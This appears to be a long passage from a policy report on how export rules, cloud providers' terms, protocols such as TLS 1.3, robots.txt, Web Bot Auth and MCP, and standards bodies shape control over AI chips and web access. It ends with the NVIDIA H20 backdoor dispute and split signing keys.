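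The limit also applies to the total across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It is unclear whether rival companies' data centres count as linked when one customer trains a model across them. The consultation closes on 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use it to comment on how BIS adds up the totals.

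The rule relies on the checks described above. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers, and exporters must investigate the data centres. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. A provider that cannot see its customer's code must rely on the customer's word or a classifier to decide whether the exemption applies. A company could rent chips for a recommender system and then use some to train a language model.

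### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Cloud companies also enforce their own terms of service, which can affect much more than AI training. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

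On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content, and found evidence supporting parts of a Guardian report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel.

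The case shows that a provider's ordinary records can reveal a lot, but that the provider may not act on them unprompted. Microsoft had records of the storage all along, but acted only after journalists had explained what was in it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so the suspension may also have come too late to deprive the unit of its data.

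### The prosecutor's email

Microsoft's part in the second case is less clear. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies risk penalties if they provide services to someone under sanctions. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

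Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, since one person can lose an account while the organisation keeps its service, but they do not show whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan.

Who closed the account may matter less to other customers than it seems. If Microsoft did, an American sanction affected a court official in the Netherlands through a cloud provider. If the court did, to protect the rest of its service, the sanction had much the same effect without Microsoft having to act. In the Israeli case Microsoft enforced its own terms, but here the pressure came from its home government, which foreign customers have no vote in choosing.

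### Europe's attempts to reduce its dependence

On 30 April 2025, before the report about Khan, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by promising to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise has some value, but Microsoft could lose in court, and an order against one named person is not an order to suspend operations in Europe.

Some public bodies have chosen to replace the software instead. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which had started before the dispute, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. The ICC itself decided that autumn to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a package developed for the German government. In January 2026, the French government announced that by 2027 its departments would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with Visio, a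 state-built video-calling tool.

The European Commission has used its purchasing power to promote a technical standard for cloud providers. In October 2025, it opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services over six years and published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for judging the bids. The framework has eight objectives, including freedom from foreign law, control over operations and a secure supply chain, and grades services from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty). Providers can ignore the framework, but they may lose the contract.

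Email and video calls are easier to replace than computing power for AI, because good alternatives exist and ordinary servers can run them. A European provider can prevent an American cloud company from interfering with a customer's account, but it will probably still buy its chips from NVIDIA, which signs their firmware and requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The European provider can also suspend its customers, so moving to it changes which company holds that power and which government can pressure that company.

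## How do network protocols decide what is possible?

A network protocol is binding in practice because two machines can communicate only if they format and order their messages in the same way. The engineers who write a protocol own few of the machines that use it and cannot penalise anyone who ignores it, whereas a cloud provider can close an account because the customer's work runs on the provider's machines.

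A web browser opens a secure connection by sending the server a list of the protocol versions and encryption methods it supports. The server picks from the list, and if it supports nothing there, the connection fails. A server can accept only a method of its own, but if just 2% of its visitors use browsers that support that method, the other 98% can't connect. Following the published standard is therefore voluntary, but in practice a server has to follow it to reach most visitors.

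Equipment already in use also constrains protocol designers. Some older network equipment dropped connections that announced an unfamiliar version of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The opening messages of TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, therefore had to look like those of version 1.2, with the real version number in a field that old equipment ignored.

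Even in a universally adopted protocol, some rules have more force than others. A machine that breaks the rules of TLS gets no connection. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay out, but a crawler that ignores the file usually still gets the page.

### What TLS 1.3 removed

Under earlier versions of TLS, a browser could choose a random secret, encrypt it with the server's public RSA key and send it. Anyone with the matching private key could recover the secret and decrypt the whole session, even one recorded years before. Many companies relied on this to inspect traffic to their own servers. They copied the server's private key to a monitoring device, which decrypted a duplicate of the traffic without taking part in the connection, a technique called passive monitoring. A thief or an intelligence agency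 with a copy of the key could do the same.

TLS 1.3 dropped this way of agreeing on a key. Packt's *Major differences between TLS versions 1.3 and 1.2*, a textbook chapter, says it also removed other features, including compression and the outdated cipher RC4. Browsers and servers now normally use *ephemeral Diffie–Hellman*, in which each side generates a new secret for every connection.

In a toy version, the browser and server both start from the public numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks the secret 7, raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The server picks the secret 3 and likewise sends 10. The browser then raises 10 to the seventh power, and the server raises 17 to the third. Each divides its result by 23 and gets the remainder 14, from which they make the encryption key. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 17 and 10. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper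 could find the secrets by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with today's computers when the numbers are as large as those TLS uses.

Both sides discard their secrets afterwards. The server uses its long-term private key only to sign the exchange, which proves its identity, so a copy of that key no longer reveals the 14. Cryptographers call this property *forward secrecy*, because stealing the key later does not expose traffic already recorded. Forward secrecy also made the companies' monitoring devices useless for TLS 1.3 traffic. No setting could restore the old method, because a server that required it could not complete a TLS 1.3 connection.

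### The banks' objection and ETSI's variant

Banks and other operators of large data centres objected that they needed to see this traffic. When the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2018) announced an alternative, it said they had to comply with regulations, fix faults, and detect malware and stolen data leaving the network. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, the IETF decided after long discussion not to standardise a proposal that would have restored this visibility. BITS, the technology division of an American financial industry group, then took the idea to ETSI, which published its version in October 2018 as "eTLS".

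The variant changes very little, and the browser needs no new software. In the toy example, the server would keep the secret 3 for many connections and give a copy to the monitoring device. The device would read the browser's 17, raise it to the third power and arrive at 14, just as the server does. The specification defines how servers share the key with what ETSI calls "key consumers", and it provides for a notice in the server's certificate to disclose that others can inspect the connection. A browser not programmed to recognise the notice will ignore it, and an annex lets operators omit the notice if they have informed the other side by some other means.

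The IETF objected to the name "eTLS", warning that it would probably confuse engineers about the security of both TLS and ETSI's protocol. ETSI had written in August 2017 that it did not plan to use "TLS" for its own work. It agreed to rename the protocol Enterprise Transport Security but defended the protocol itself, arguing that the IETF was perfecting a protocol for "end-to-end traffic invisibility" while some industries had other needs. The name mattered because a customer told that a connection uses TLS 1.3 will assume it has forward secrecy.

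ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) also argues on practical grounds that if companies could not inspect TLS 1.3, they might block it at the edge of their networks, and their users would fall back on older, less secure protocols. This was a serious point in 2018, when TLS 1.2 still offered RSA key exchange, but it will become weaker as that option disappears. Aviram's IETF draft, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (2026), would retire RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 as well.

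Companies have found other ways to monitor traffic. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (2024), a preliminary guide from the American standards agency, describes several that comply with existing standards. One is "break and inspect", in which a device between the browser and the server accepts the browser's connection, reads the traffic and forwards it over a second connection to the server. This takes more equipment than copying one key, and it gives attackers another place where they could read all the traffic.

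TLS 1.3 ended one easy form of monitoring, but it could not stop a server's own operator from monitoring connections. The server must hold the secrets it uses, and no protocol can prevent it from passing them on. A browser could detect that it received the same value, such as 10, on every visit, but only if its makers had programmed it to check. The exchange reliably enforces what both machines need to connect, but has much less control over what either does with its secrets afterwards.

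### The IETF on wiretapping and mass surveillance

In 1999, members of the IETF debated whether to build wiretapping functions into Internet standards, which would have made it easier for network operators to meet legal demands for interception. The debate took four months and thousands of messages, according to a *Wired* report listed in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and*. In RFC 2804 (2000), the IETF answered "no".

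The reasons in RFC 2804 are mostly about jurisdiction and security rather than the ethics of surveillance. Interception laws differ widely among the countries where people use IETF protocols, so the IETF thought that bodies working under a single legal system were better placed to write interception functions. It also wanted the security properties of Internet connections to be as well known as possible. RFC 2804 encourages engineers to publish interception methods so that others can find the flaws.

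In 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British surveillance, the IETF published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. It commits the IETF's working groups to treating mass surveillance as a technical attack and to making it harder or more expensive where they can. This applies whatever the motive for the monitoring, because a protocol that resists criminals will also resist governments.

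These two documents did not quite settle the argument about TLS 1.3. RFC 2804 defines wiretapping as delivering information to a third party without the knowledge of the sender or any recipient. That definition does not cover a bank that decrypts traffic to its own servers, because the bank is the recipient and knows about the decryption. RFC 7258 also accepts that making networks unmanageable in order to resist surveillance would be unacceptable, and the banks could fairly cite that sentence. The stronger objection was that nobody can limit a key-sharing method to banks. The same server software would work equally well for a government that had ordered a company to hand over its keys.

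### A request to stay out

Crawlers collect pages for search engines and, increasingly, to train AI models. Since 1994, websites have used a file called robots.txt to list the paths that particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should not visit. The IETF published the format as RFC 9309 in 2022. A crawler is supposed to read the file before it requests anything else, but the server will normally send a page to a crawler that has not read it. RFC 9309 states that its rules are not a form of access authorization.

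The rules also do not address pages that a program fetches because a person has just asked a question. AI assistants do this constantly, and such fetches grew more than fifteenfold on one large network during 2025. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors disagree about whether robots.txt covers them. OpenAI states that the rules "may not apply" to its ChatGPT-User fetcher because a human initiates each request. Anthropic states that its bots respect the file, without an exemption for such requests, and xAI's documentation does not address the matter.

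Chen and colleagues tested what the fetchers actually did. They set up two websites, filled the pages with codes that no model could guess, and asked AI services questions they could answer only by reading the pages. Each web address carried a tag showing which service had received it, so the researchers could recognise a fetcher from the server's log even if it concealed its identity. They ran the tests between September and November 2026.

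| Vendor | How the fetcher identifies itself | Typical requests per question | Source addresses | Did it request robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | 235 | Never observed |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | 47 | Before 99.9% of page requests, within the hour |
| xAI | As an ordinary browser | 6 | 7,774 | None attributable to it |

A fetcher that never reads robots.txt can obey it only by chance. But the test sites' robots.txt allowed everything, so the researchers did not observe any fetcher entering a forbidden page. The finding is less certain for xAI than for OpenAI. xAI's requests look like they come from a person's browser, and the researchers could not put a tag in the address of robots.txt, so they might have missed an xAI request for the file.

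Other voluntary requests were no more effective. A busy server can reply with a Retry-After header, which specifies how long to wait before trying again. When Chen and colleagues sent one set to ten seconds, no service waited and then retried. In an earlier experiment they cite, scrapers complied less as the rules in robots.txt became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

The number of popular sites with rules about AI crawlers in robots.txt grew quickly at first and then more slowly, according to research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that rights holders cannot always influence the file. This would apply to an illustrator whose pictures appear on someone else's site.

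The IETF's AI Preferences working group is drafting a standard vocabulary that would let sites state more precisely which uses of their content they accept. A newspaper could, for example, allow search engines but refuse AI training. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for attaching terms of payment to web pages, cites version 07 of that draft and lists it as work in progress. A finished vocabulary would remove the excuse that a site's wishes were unclear, but it would not make anyone follow them.

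### A signature at the door

A site can also refuse to send the page. Luo's *Somesite I Used to Crawl* suggests that about 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively blocked AI crawlers, while about 11% restricted them in robots.txt. However, a site has to recognise a crawler to block it. Most crawlers give a name in a header called User-Agent, but the sender can write anything there, so blocking by name works only on crawlers that give their real names. Blocking by network address is not much better against a fetcher like xAI's, whose requests came from more than a thousand networks.

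A proposal called Web Bot Auth, which the IETF is also developing, replaces the name with a digital signature:

1. The bot's operator publishes a public key at a known web address.
2. The bot signs part of each request with the private key, including the name of the site and an expiry time.
3. The site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever policy it has for that operator.

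The site's name and the expiry time prevent an impostor from copying a signed request and reusing it on another site or much later. As with a chip's attestation, the signature establishes only identity. A bot can sign a request correctly and still use the page to train a model against the owner's wishes. Chen and colleagues think that any mechanism for enforcing a site owner's wishes needs this kind of identity first, because a site cannot punish a bot it cannot recognise next time.

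The punishment comes from companies such as Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors to filter and speed up traffic. More than 20% of web domains use it. In July 2025, it began to block AI training crawlers by default on all new domains (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). A year later, *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, set out a fuller system. Cloudflare sorts bots by purpose, including search, training, and acting as a person's agent, and site owners choose which purposes to allow. It blocks unverified bots by default. To get a bot verified, its operator must identify it honestly and not abuse the access it receives.

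Cloudflare also adds site owners' preferences to robots.txt for customers who let it manage the file, and a bot that it finds abusing those preferences will lose its verified status. The preference is still only a line of text, but a crawler that ignores it could now lose access to a fifth of the web's domains. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", and the description seems fair for a company whose business depends on crawling widely and openly.

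Cloudflare's blocking is less of a deterrent to a bot that passes for a human. Browsers do not sign their requests, so Cloudflare cannot block everything unsigned without blocking people too, and has to guess from behaviour which visitors are bots. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research showing that browsing agents can be recognised by their behaviour, but that the puzzles sites use to stop them do not do so reliably. It is uncertain how much the law will help. In August 2026, an American appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The dispute was about the developer's decision not to identify the agent in the User-Agent header.

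Blocking also controls only the first fetch of a page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each kept copies of pages and used them to answer other customers' questions. A publisher that charges for every fetch might be paid once for a page used in a thousand answers, and its server log would record only one visit.

### Who gains from the barrier

Site owners can now block crawlers that they could previously only ask to stay away. Cloudflare gains even more control, because it defines the categories, decides which bots are trustworthy, and sets the defaults, which many customers will never change. It also has a commercial interest because it runs a marketplace where crawlers pay for access.

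Google's case shows the limits of this power. Its crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for both search and AI training, as do Apple's and Microsoft's. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would block such crawlers on any site that had chosen to block training. Google would have had to use separate crawlers for search and training or lose access to a large part of the web, but the sites would have risked disappearing from Google's search results. By late August, Cloudflare had changed the plan. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, a site could now disallow training through a line in robots.txt, and mixed-purpose crawlers that cooperated would keep their access for search.

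Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the result as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft that labels cooperating crawlers "Accountable". Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that when the model launched in September, Google and Apple already honoured requests not to train on a site's content, but Microsoft's Bing did not yet honour the robots.txt rule. Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) adds that Bing planned to do so from early 2027, and that 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training while fewer than 1% blocked search.

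Those two percentages largely explain the outcome. Almost no site can do without Google's results, so Cloudflare would have hurt its own customers by carrying out its threat. A new search company lacks that protection, and its crawler stays blocked if Cloudflare does not verify it. Small operators therefore face a firm barrier, while the largest once again face only a request, though one that is monitored more closely than before.

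Lee and Becker concede that trust of this kind may not extend beyond those "who can afford to be identifiable". An amateur archivist may have good reasons to read a public website anonymously, as may a researcher investigating the company that runs it. If more bots disguise themselves as people, sites may start to demand proof of identity from people too.

### Protocols for AI agents

Newer protocols cover what an AI agent does after it has been given access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. Anthropic released it in November 2024. In December 2025 it transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents pass tasks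 to each other, in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Engineers from the large AI and cloud companies still do much of the work on both protocols.

Adoption gives these protocols the same force as TLS. A company that wants AI applications to use its product will offer an MCP connection if that is what the applications support. But a common format for requests does not determine which requests an agent may make. Suppose a user lets an agent read a calendar but not change it. The application receives a *token*, a string of characters that stands for this permission, and sends it with each request. If the agent tries to delete a meeting, the calendar's server can refuse because the token does not cover deletion.

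The MCP specification of November 2025 contains rules of very different strength:

| Rule | Status in the specification | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The application presents a valid token to a server that requires one | Required | The server refuses the request |
| The server checks that the token was issued for it | Required | The exchange still works, and a token meant for another service may be accepted |
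| A person can refuse before a tool acts | Recommended | The tool acts anyway |
| A label marks a tool as read-only | A hint, which applications should not trust from an unknown server | The tool may still change data |

Only the rule in the top row enforces itself, and only where a server demands a token, because the specification makes authorization optional. The specification makes the second rule equally mandatory, but an application cannot tell whether a server has carried out the check. The specification states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and it leaves much of that work to developers.

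A2A has a similar division. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and the credentials it requires, and it must check those credentials on every request. The operator of the receiving agent decides what an authenticated agent may do. Signing the card is also optional, so an agent that doesn't check a card's origin could accept a false description of another agent. Under both protocols, a permission is binding only if whoever controls the data or tool checks it. A user's instruction to "ask me first" depends on the application that runs the agent, and the server can't tell whether the user was asked.

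## Who writes the standards, and who trusts them?

Engineers debated on a public mailing list before removing RSA key exchange from TLS 1.3. NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds through an announcement. Many companies must accept both decisions although they had no part in either, so it matters who made them and how. It matters even more to a foreign government whose citizens depend on the affected products.

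### Four ways to write a rule

At the IETF, anyone can post a draft and join a working group's mailing list. Participants speak as individuals, not for their employers. The group's chairs decide when it has reached *rough consensus*, without relying on a vote count. Pete Resnick's IETF guide *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that the chairs must ask whether the group has properly answered each objection. A proposal with a hundred supporters can therefore fail if five opponents have found a real flaw. It can also pass with only five supporters, even against a hundred opponents, if the opponents have no technical argument. The draft then goes to the whole IETF for comment and to a steering group of about 15 people for approval.

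Each country in ISO has one member, its national standards body, which gathers experts (mostly from companies) and casts a single vote. A late draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only votes come from 20 participating countries, split 14 to 6, the draft fails despite 70% support because 30% voted against it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also lets companies join the work, but only governments vote. If a text has regulatory implications, one government can stop it by objecting at the approval meeting.

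Industry consortia sell membership to companies. At the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM specification, the members that pay most sit on the board, and those that pay least can use the specifications but have little say in drafting them. The Open Compute Project, which publishes Caliptra, is more open, since people can follow its project calls without paying.

A single vendor can skip all of this. Its managers decide, and they may consult large customers first or nobody at all.

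| Setting | Who takes part | Cost | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual | Mailing lists are free; attending a meeting costs several hundred dollars, plus travel | To the chairs, then up through the steering group to the Internet Architecture Board |
| ISO | National delegations, from more than 160 countries | Varies by country | By a national body, up to ISO's council |
| ITU | 194 governments; more than 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies | About 32,000 Swiss francs a year for a large company | By governments, at later meetings |
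| Consortium | Member companies | From nothing to tens of thousands of dollars a year | To the consortium's own board |
| Single vendor | The vendor's staff | None | Whatever the vendor offers, or a court |

A formal right of appeal is a poor guide to who can get a decision changed. Cloudflare offered no appeal against its plan to block mixed-purpose crawlers, but changed the plan within two months because its customers could not do without Google. An IETF participant can appeal through several levels, but will probably lose unless the chairs ignored an argument or broke the procedure.

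### Arriving early, with engineers

The IETF's mailing lists are free, but contributing to a standard takes a lot of engineers' paid time. Someone who spends one day a week on a standard for four years gives it about 190 working days. The IETF also meets three times a year, typically with around 1,000 people in person and several hundred more online. Large technology companies can send many of the attendees.

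In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that firms gain influence in international standards bodies when they learn of a proposal early and can send people with the technical knowledge to shape it. Once a draft exists, its supporters have built products and alliances around it, and a late objector has to persuade them to undo that work. Money helps pay for staff but does not replace early information.

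Büthe and Mattli argue that how early firms hear about ISO's work depends on how their country organises standard-setting. European countries usually have one central standards body, which passes news from ISO to domestic firms and takes an agreed position back to ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations and a weak body coordinating them. Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms on both continents and found that this put American companies at a disadvantage at ISO and its electrical counterpart, despite their size.

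The IETF has no national delegations, so that part of the theory does not apply to it, but the point about timing does. In 2014, for example, the working group agreed to drop RSA key exchange from TLS 1.3. The banks could afford to send engineers but did not send them soon enough, and by the time their representative objected on the mailing list in September 2016, the rest of the design relied on the change.

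### Technical questions and political ones

Laura DeNardis, a scholar of Internet governance, argues in *Protocol Politics* (2009) that designing a protocol is political because it settles matters, such as privacy, that societies normally settle in public. One of her cases is IPv6, the newer format for Internet addresses. In an early method, the network supplied the first 64 of an address's 128 binary digits, and the device filled in the rest from its permanent hardware number. When someone took a laptop from home to a café, the first half of its address changed but the second half stayed the same, so a website could recognise the laptop in both places. In 2001, the IETF published a way to use random numbers instead. Engineers designed both methods, and no legislature had considered either.

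Defenders of leaving such decisions to experts usually argue that experts reach better answers faster. The claim that their answers are better is well supported for technical questions. Cryptographers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 while the IETF was still writing it, and in 2016 one team found that a proposed feature would have let an attacker impersonate a user, a flaw few parliamentary committees could have found. The designers fixed it before publication.

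The claim that standards are made faster than laws is weaker. TLS 1.3 took more than four years from first draft to publication, while the EU's AI Act took a little over three from proposal to law. Vendors do move quickly, but mainly because they don't need anyone else to agree.

Experts also have to decide questions that their expertise cannot settle. A cryptographer can prove that copying a server's key exposes recorded traffic, but not that this risk outweighs a bank's need to inspect its traffic. DeNardis is persuasive about such choices, but her argument does not show that legislatures would choose better. A national legislature would also face the problem that foreigners use the protocol.

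### WAPI and New IP

In 2003, China announced that wireless networking equipment sold there must use WAPI, a Chinese security standard, instead of the one built into Wi-Fi. It had a reasonable technical complaint, because researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original encryption two years earlier. But it kept WAPI's cipher secret and gave it only to selected Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of these companies, possibly a competitor, and share technical details of its product with them.

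American officials protested that the requirement was a trade barrier, and Intel said it would not meet the June 2004 deadline. That April, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. It then submitted WAPI to ISO and published the cipher in 2006, but that year the national bodies chose the improved Wi-Fi security standard. The Chinese delegation complained that the process had been unfair. Many manufacturers later supported both standards in phones for the Chinese market. Foreign firms' refusal to trust a secret cipher from Beijing was partly justified, and so was China's conclusion that an American-led standard had won partly through politics.

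The dispute over New IP was partly about which body should write the rules. At the ITU in 2019, Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed designing a new network protocol, which they said future uses such as holographic calls would need. Critics feared that it would give network operators, and through them governments, more control over who could communicate. Huawei replied that the design was purely technical.

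In 2020 the IETF told the ITU that existing protocols could evolve to meet the needs cited for New IP, and that a separate design would make networks harder to connect. The ITU did not take up New IP as a whole, although parts of it returned in smaller proposals. The IETF's answer was technically sound, but it also defended the IETF's own position. A government with few engineers at the IETF has the same single vote at the ITU as every other government, so it may prefer the ITU whatever it thinks of New IP's technical merits.

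### The H20 dispute

The most serious dispute so far concerns chip features that may not exist. In July 2025, the Trump administration had just lifted a restriction on the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100 that NVIDIA designed for China. Congress was considering a bill to require location verification in exported chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors.

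Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and submit evidence. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' proposals and said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. It did not describe any test of an H20. The maximum fine for a violation was 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for NVIDIA, but a formal security review could have done real damage. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

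NVIDIA replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposes such features in principle. NVIDIA argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It accepts software such as "find my phone" because the user chooses to turn it on.

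Even if the denial is true, a Chinese buyer may still be uneasy. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper family as the H100, whose firmware only NVIDIA can sign, and an update might be enough to add permits. A buyer therefore has to trust both today's firmware and whatever NVIDIA might sign under pressure from the US government. The buyer can refuse an update, but would then miss security fixes. NVIDIA's distinction between software that customers choose and software imposed on them has also become harder to maintain since it made Fleet Intelligence a condition for some cloud providers.

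What China did next went well beyond the H20:

- In August 2025, the government reportedly discouraged the use of certain foreign AI chips, according to Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade restrictions.
- In September, the regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made to comply with American rules, and to cancel their orders, as Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands.
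- By November, it had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).
- In January 2026, as the United States opened the way for sales of the much more powerful H200, Chinese customs officials said that it could not enter the country. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted* quotes one person calling this "basically a ban for now".

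The ban had exceptions. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why they needed them. By November, several large companies had each received about 10,000, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong without approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

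This pattern fits industrial policy at least as well as fear of a kill switch. Officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for running finished models, which protects Chinese chipmakers in a part of the market where they can compete. A government convinced that Washington could switch off the H200 would be unlikely to want its best laboratories to train on it. But it might accept a small number, because losing 10,000 chips would hurt a company without ruining it. Both motives lead to much the same policy, so outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.

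Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in China in its latest quarter, but had stopped shipments by 18 November and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. The American rule on remote access took effect the next day.

### Do controls speed up rival chips?

Critics say the H20 dispute shows the drawbacks of built-in controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the more buyers associate American chips with enforcement, the more easily competitors can market themselves as trustworthy. It draws a parallel with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they feared it could be controlled through its software. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that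 each new monitoring condition gives a country another reason to build its own computing capacity, and so may shorten the period in which the United States has influence.

Later news seems to support them. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 NVIDIA budget to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2 December 2026). It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, so half would be at least 15 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes.

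But these companies were responding to the risk of losing access to NVIDIA's chips, which is different from distrusting something inside them. The remote-access rule threatened overseas data centres that supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power, according to an estimate reported in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). China had also been trying for years to depend less on American technology. Tang and Tran judge that permission to buy H200s did not change that effort, so a promise to leave out location checks probably would not have either.

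CNAS argues that officials restrict whole countries because they cannot tell where chips go, and that these restrictions themselves encourage foreign firms to drop American suppliers. A reliable built-in check could allow narrower restrictions and more sales. This is plausible for a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf who wants NVIDIA's chips and has nothing to hide, but much less so for China, which the check is meant to exclude.

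Redirecting budgets also does not by itself increase the supply of chips. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity and that some buyers faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that implies Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 comparable accelerators in 2026, fewer than the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow.

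Built-in controls therefore probably strengthen the shift to Chinese chips that export restrictions and Chinese policy had already started, though nobody has measured by how much. In the short run, China's limited manufacturing capacity slows that shift. Over ten years, the extra demand could matter more, because it gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers while they improve.

### Sharing the key

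Petrie and colleagues' options for FlexHEG include ensuring that no government can sign a rule change alone, which addresses the fear that one government could change the rules on everyone's chips.

The toy RSA key from earlier shows how this can work. The private key was 7, and signing the number 4 gave 16. Suppose two states split the key into 3 and 4:

1. The first state raises 4 to the third power, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder is 31.
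2. The second state raises 4 to the fourth power, which gives 256, and divides by 33. The remainder is 25.
3. Anyone can multiply 31 by 25, which gives 775, and divide by 33. The remainder is 16, the correct signature.

Neither state has to reveal its share, and the chip checks the result with the same public key as before. More elaborate schemes can let any three of five holders sign, so that losing one share does not disable the system.

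The number of signatures required is a political choice. If three of five states must sign, three can impose a rule on the other two, but if all five must sign, each has a veto. A veto lets a state block unwanted new rules, but FlexHEG chips might also need a signed update every three months to keep running. One state could then stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign. The group could require unanimity for new rules and only three signatures for renewals, but three hostile states could still withhold the renewals that the other two need.

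The domain name system already has shared control of an important key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates Internet names, uses two secure sites to store the key that protects the system's top level. Seven volunteers hold credentials for each site, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the key. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies in which the key is used. The volunteers come from different countries, but both sites are in the United States.

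Splitting a key helps little if the holders answer to the same government. The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993, let officials unlock messages it encrypted with a key that would be split between two American agencies. The split offered Americans some protection against one dishonest agency, but gave foreign buyers almost none against the United States.

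Even a well-designed arrangement would cover only the rules that carry a shared signature. A manufacturer could hide another control in the circuits and activate it without the key. China would have to inspect the design and the factory before it could rely on the signatures, so NVIDIA would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to a country that is trying to replace it.

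## How do laws and built-in rules work together?

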